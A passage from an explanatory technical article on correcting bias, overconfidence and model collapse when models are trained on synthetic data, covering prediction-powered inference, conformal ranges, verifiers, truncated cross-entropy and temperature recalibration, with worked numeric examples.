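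Developers can apply the same correction when they train a student. They add the average penalty on synthetic labels to the difference between the penalties on real and synthetic labels for the same inputs. Simeone and Romano point out that a weighted mixture keeps some of the generator's bias unless the synthetic weight is zero, while the correction removes the bias on average. For example, if people answer yes 70% of the time and the generator answers yes for them 90% of the time, the correction is −20 points, and the student learns about 70%.

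### Prediction ranges with a guaranteed minimum

Prediction-powered inference gives an interval for a quantity such as an average, while conformal prediction gives a range that should contain the next individual outcome. For example, researchers can take 100 real cases not used in training, calculate how far the model's prediction missed each one, and sort the misses by size. They then use the 96th smallest miss as the margin on either side of every new prediction. If new cases come from the same population as those 100, the ranges contain the outcome at least 95% of the time on average.

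This guarantee holds for any model, including a student trained entirely on data from a bad generator. The student's mistakes make the ranges wider but don't make them miss more often than permitted. However, the method needs enough real cases. Simeone and Romano suggest dividing a number between 10 and 100 by the permitted miss rate, which gives 200 to 2,000 cases for 95% ranges, where the permitted miss rate is 5%.

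Synthetic-powered predictive inference adds synthetic cases when real ones are scarce. Its general version calculates three margins:

- a 95% margin from the real and synthetic cases together
- a 95% margin from the real cases alone, which serves as an upper limit
- a margin from the real cases alone at a lower level, such as 90%, which serves as a lower limit

Suppose the lower limit is 16 and the upper limit is 20. If the combined data give a margin of 18, the method uses 18. If they give 13, perhaps because the synthetic cases vary too little, it uses 16. If they give 25, it uses 20.

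When the synthetic cases closely resemble the real ones, the ranges have close to 95% coverage and are more stable than ranges from a few real cases. However poor the synthetic cases are, coverage averaged over all cases is still at least 90%, a minimum the researcher chooses in advance. Coverage for a small group can be much lower.

### Checking answers before training

Developers can also check synthetic data one example at a time and train only on what passes. The checker, often called a verifier, may be a person, a program or another model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a verifier has to be. In their simplest theory, each question has two possible answers. The generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the student learns the right answers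 if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time. Without a verifier, most of the training data is wrong, and so is the student. If a verifier keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the surviving data contains two right answers for every wrong one (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), so even this imperfect verifier is good enough. It raises the error rate the generator can have before wrong answers outnumber right ones from 50% to 75%.

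Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a matrix's behaviour. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate for only 19%. The model's own ratings were therefore a poor way to pick out its good answers. A second model trained on 10 million unchecked answers from the first did worse than the first, while perfect checking nearly doubled accuracy.

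A model that is better at a task is not always better at verifying synthetic data for it. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and compared ways of selecting some of them for training. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as random selection. Selection by Llama 2 worked better, possibly because it tended to choose examples that were easy to learn. The best method kept the summaries that most resembled human ones. A model trained on an eighth of the generated summaries, selected this way, outperformed one trained on all the human summaries. But this method needed the human summaries to make its selection, so real data still guided the training.

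These results concern accuracy, and checking can affect confidence differently. When a question has one right answer, removing wrong answers should move the student's probability towards the truth. When people differ on the answer, checking can move the student's probability away from the real split of opinion. Suppose 70% of people would answer yes, the generator reproduces that split exactly, and a verifier that favours typical answers keeps 90% of the yeses and 50% of the noes. The remaining answers are 81% yes, so a student trained on them will be overconfident by 11 points, even though the generator was calibrated.

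### Early gains that reverse

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own output after a verifier has filtered it. In the paper's linear regression setting, the verifier accepts only examples that are roughly consistent with its own estimate of the truth, which may be wrong. Filtering makes the model's estimate less noisy but pulls it towards the verifier's estimate. The model improves as long as the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias.

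Over many rounds, the student's estimate converges to the verifier's. Suppose the true value is 50, the verifier's estimate is 51, and the student starts at 48. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 51, and noise is negligible, the student changes as follows:

| Round | Student's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 50.7 | 0.7 |
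| Limit | 51.0 | 1.0 |

The estimate is almost perfect after five rounds and then gets worse, but it still ends up closer to the truth than it began. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

This process can also produce misleading error bars. If the amount of checked data keeps growing, the final estimate no longer depends on the original real sample. Separate runs all end close to 51, even when they start from different real samples, so the spread between them gives almost no indication of the error of 1.

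Yi and colleagues saw early gains that later levelled off in two experiments with generative models. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. Its distance from real images, on a standard measure, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The strongest verifier had itself trained on those 60,000 digits, so much of the improvement probably came from real images that the generator had not trained on. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. In the second experiment, a verifier compared a small language model's news summaries with human ones, and the model also improved at first and then levelled off.

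*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when every round used the same amount of filtered data, performance on its tasks first improved and then declined. Increasing the amount from round to round generally gave steadier progress.

### Selection that narrows the data

A verifier can cause model collapse if it is based on only part of the real distribution. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital or bank that can't share its records and checks synthetic data against them. Its verifier favours data that resemble local cases and rejects realistic examples of cases that are rare in those records.

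Qiao and colleagues model this as choosing the generated values closest to a fixed target. They prove that the variance of the data shrinks to zero even if the developer keeps all earlier data, a practice that prevents collapse when there is no selection. The proof assumes normally distributed data and a starting point close enough to the target.

The loss of spread can be large even when the verifier's target is exactly right. Suppose that in each round a generator fits a normal curve to the pool and draws values from it, and the verifier keeps the half nearest the true average. The retained values have 38% of the generator's standard deviation. If the developer adds as many of them each round as there were real values at the start, the standard deviation of the whole pool falls to 37% of the original after ten rounds. The generator's 95% range then contains only about 53% of real values.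 In the earlier example of accumulation without selection, with 100 values per round, the generator's 95% range contained 94–95% of real values.

The later decline in variance is slow, following a power law in the number of rounds, but it doesn't stop. As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues combine information from several institutions into a shared reference without pooling raw records. In their experiments, selection based on this broader reference preserved more variety than selection based on local data.

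### Skipping tokens the model already predicts

Developers who don't know which data are synthetic can change the training penalty instead. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, found that a fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to tokens in text it had not met before. They therefore proposed truncated cross-entropy, which ignores any token that the model already predicts with more than a chosen probability, such as 90%:

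- penalty = −log p, if p is at most 0.9
- penalty = 0, if p is above 0.9

The aim is to preserve the tail by making training depend more on unlikely tokens. For a normal distribution, this resembles fitting the curve only to values far from the center, which gives a larger spread and can offset the narrowing from repeated sampling. The threshold has to be chosen carefully because, in a simulation, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of spread, but at 0.80 the spread could grow without limit.

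Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on small Llama and Gemma language models over six stages. At each stage, the current model rewrote all the earlier data and the team added new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 17%. They report that models trained with truncated cross-entropy could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. They judged collapse by factual recall, reasoning and grammar, not by whether confidence matched accuracy.

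Judging from its formula, truncated cross-entropy should restrain very high confidence whether or not that confidence is mistaken. Suppose the threshold is 90% and 95% of the training answers to a question are yes. When the model's probability of yes is above 90%, the yeses have no effect and the noes push it down. Below 90%, the yeses push it up again. The model therefore stays near 90%, even if 95% is correct. If instead 86% of the training answers are yes and the correct figure is 70%, the threshold never applies and the model learns 86%.

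### Recalibrating after training

The most direct way to correct stated probabilities is to compare them with real outcomes. A developer takes labelled real examples that the student has not trained on and chooses the temperature that best fits the student's confidences to the outcomes.

The number of real examples limits how precisely the developer can set the temperature. In the earlier example of 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 were right, the best temperature was about 2.6, but anything from 1.7 to 4.9 would be plausible. With 1,000 examples, the range narrows to about 2.2 to 3.1.

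The calibration examples must also be real, because a student that has copied its generator's probabilities will look perfectly calibrated on more of the generator's output. A single temperature cannot correct opposite errors. If a student is 20 points overconfident about medicine and 20 points underconfident about law, the two errors can cancel in the average.

Sumit and colleagues tested a way to update the temperature without new labels. They calibrated the original model on labelled questions and recorded the average entropy of its predictions. After each round of self-training, they chose the temperature that brought the entropy back to that level. For all but one of the training methods, this gave an expected calibration error within 0.010 of the error from refitting the temperature on labelled questions. The exception was label smoothing, which spreads some probability over other answers.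 Its error was 0.102 with the entropy method and 0.081 with refitting.

Entropy matching worked in these experiments partly because accuracy barely changed. If accuracy had fallen from 57% to 40%, restoring the original entropy would have kept average confidence at roughly 57%, leaving the model about 17 points overconfident. The method can detect a change in confidence, but checking whether accuracy has also changed requires labelled real data.

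### What each method corrects

The table compares the methods by the three meanings of overconfidence: error bars that are too short, missing tails, and stated probabilities that are too high. A prediction range counts as a stated probability because it applies to an individual outcome.

| Method | Which fault it addresses | Real data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting synthetic data | None directly, though it reduces the estimate's error | Held-out examples for choosing the weight |
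| Prediction-powered inference | Error bars | Outcomes for a random sample, and real inputs for everyone |
| Synthetic-powered predictive inference | Stated probabilities, as prediction ranges | Held-out cases with known outcomes |
| Checking by a verifier | None directly, though it removes wrong answers and may worsen missing tails | Whatever the verifier needs to judge answers across the whole distribution |
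| Truncated cross-entropy | Missing tails and some very high confidence | None beyond the training data |
| Temperature fitted to real outcomes | Stated probabilities | Held-out labelled examples, again after further training |
| Entropy matching | Stated probabilities, if accuracy is stable | Labelled examples once, then unlabelled inputs |

Several of these methods can't use the same real records, because a developer can't fairly measure a generator's error with the records used to fit it. The generator's output shares the sampling error of those records, so it would look accurate against them even when both are wrong. To measure the error, the developer has to set some real records aside before fitting the generator.
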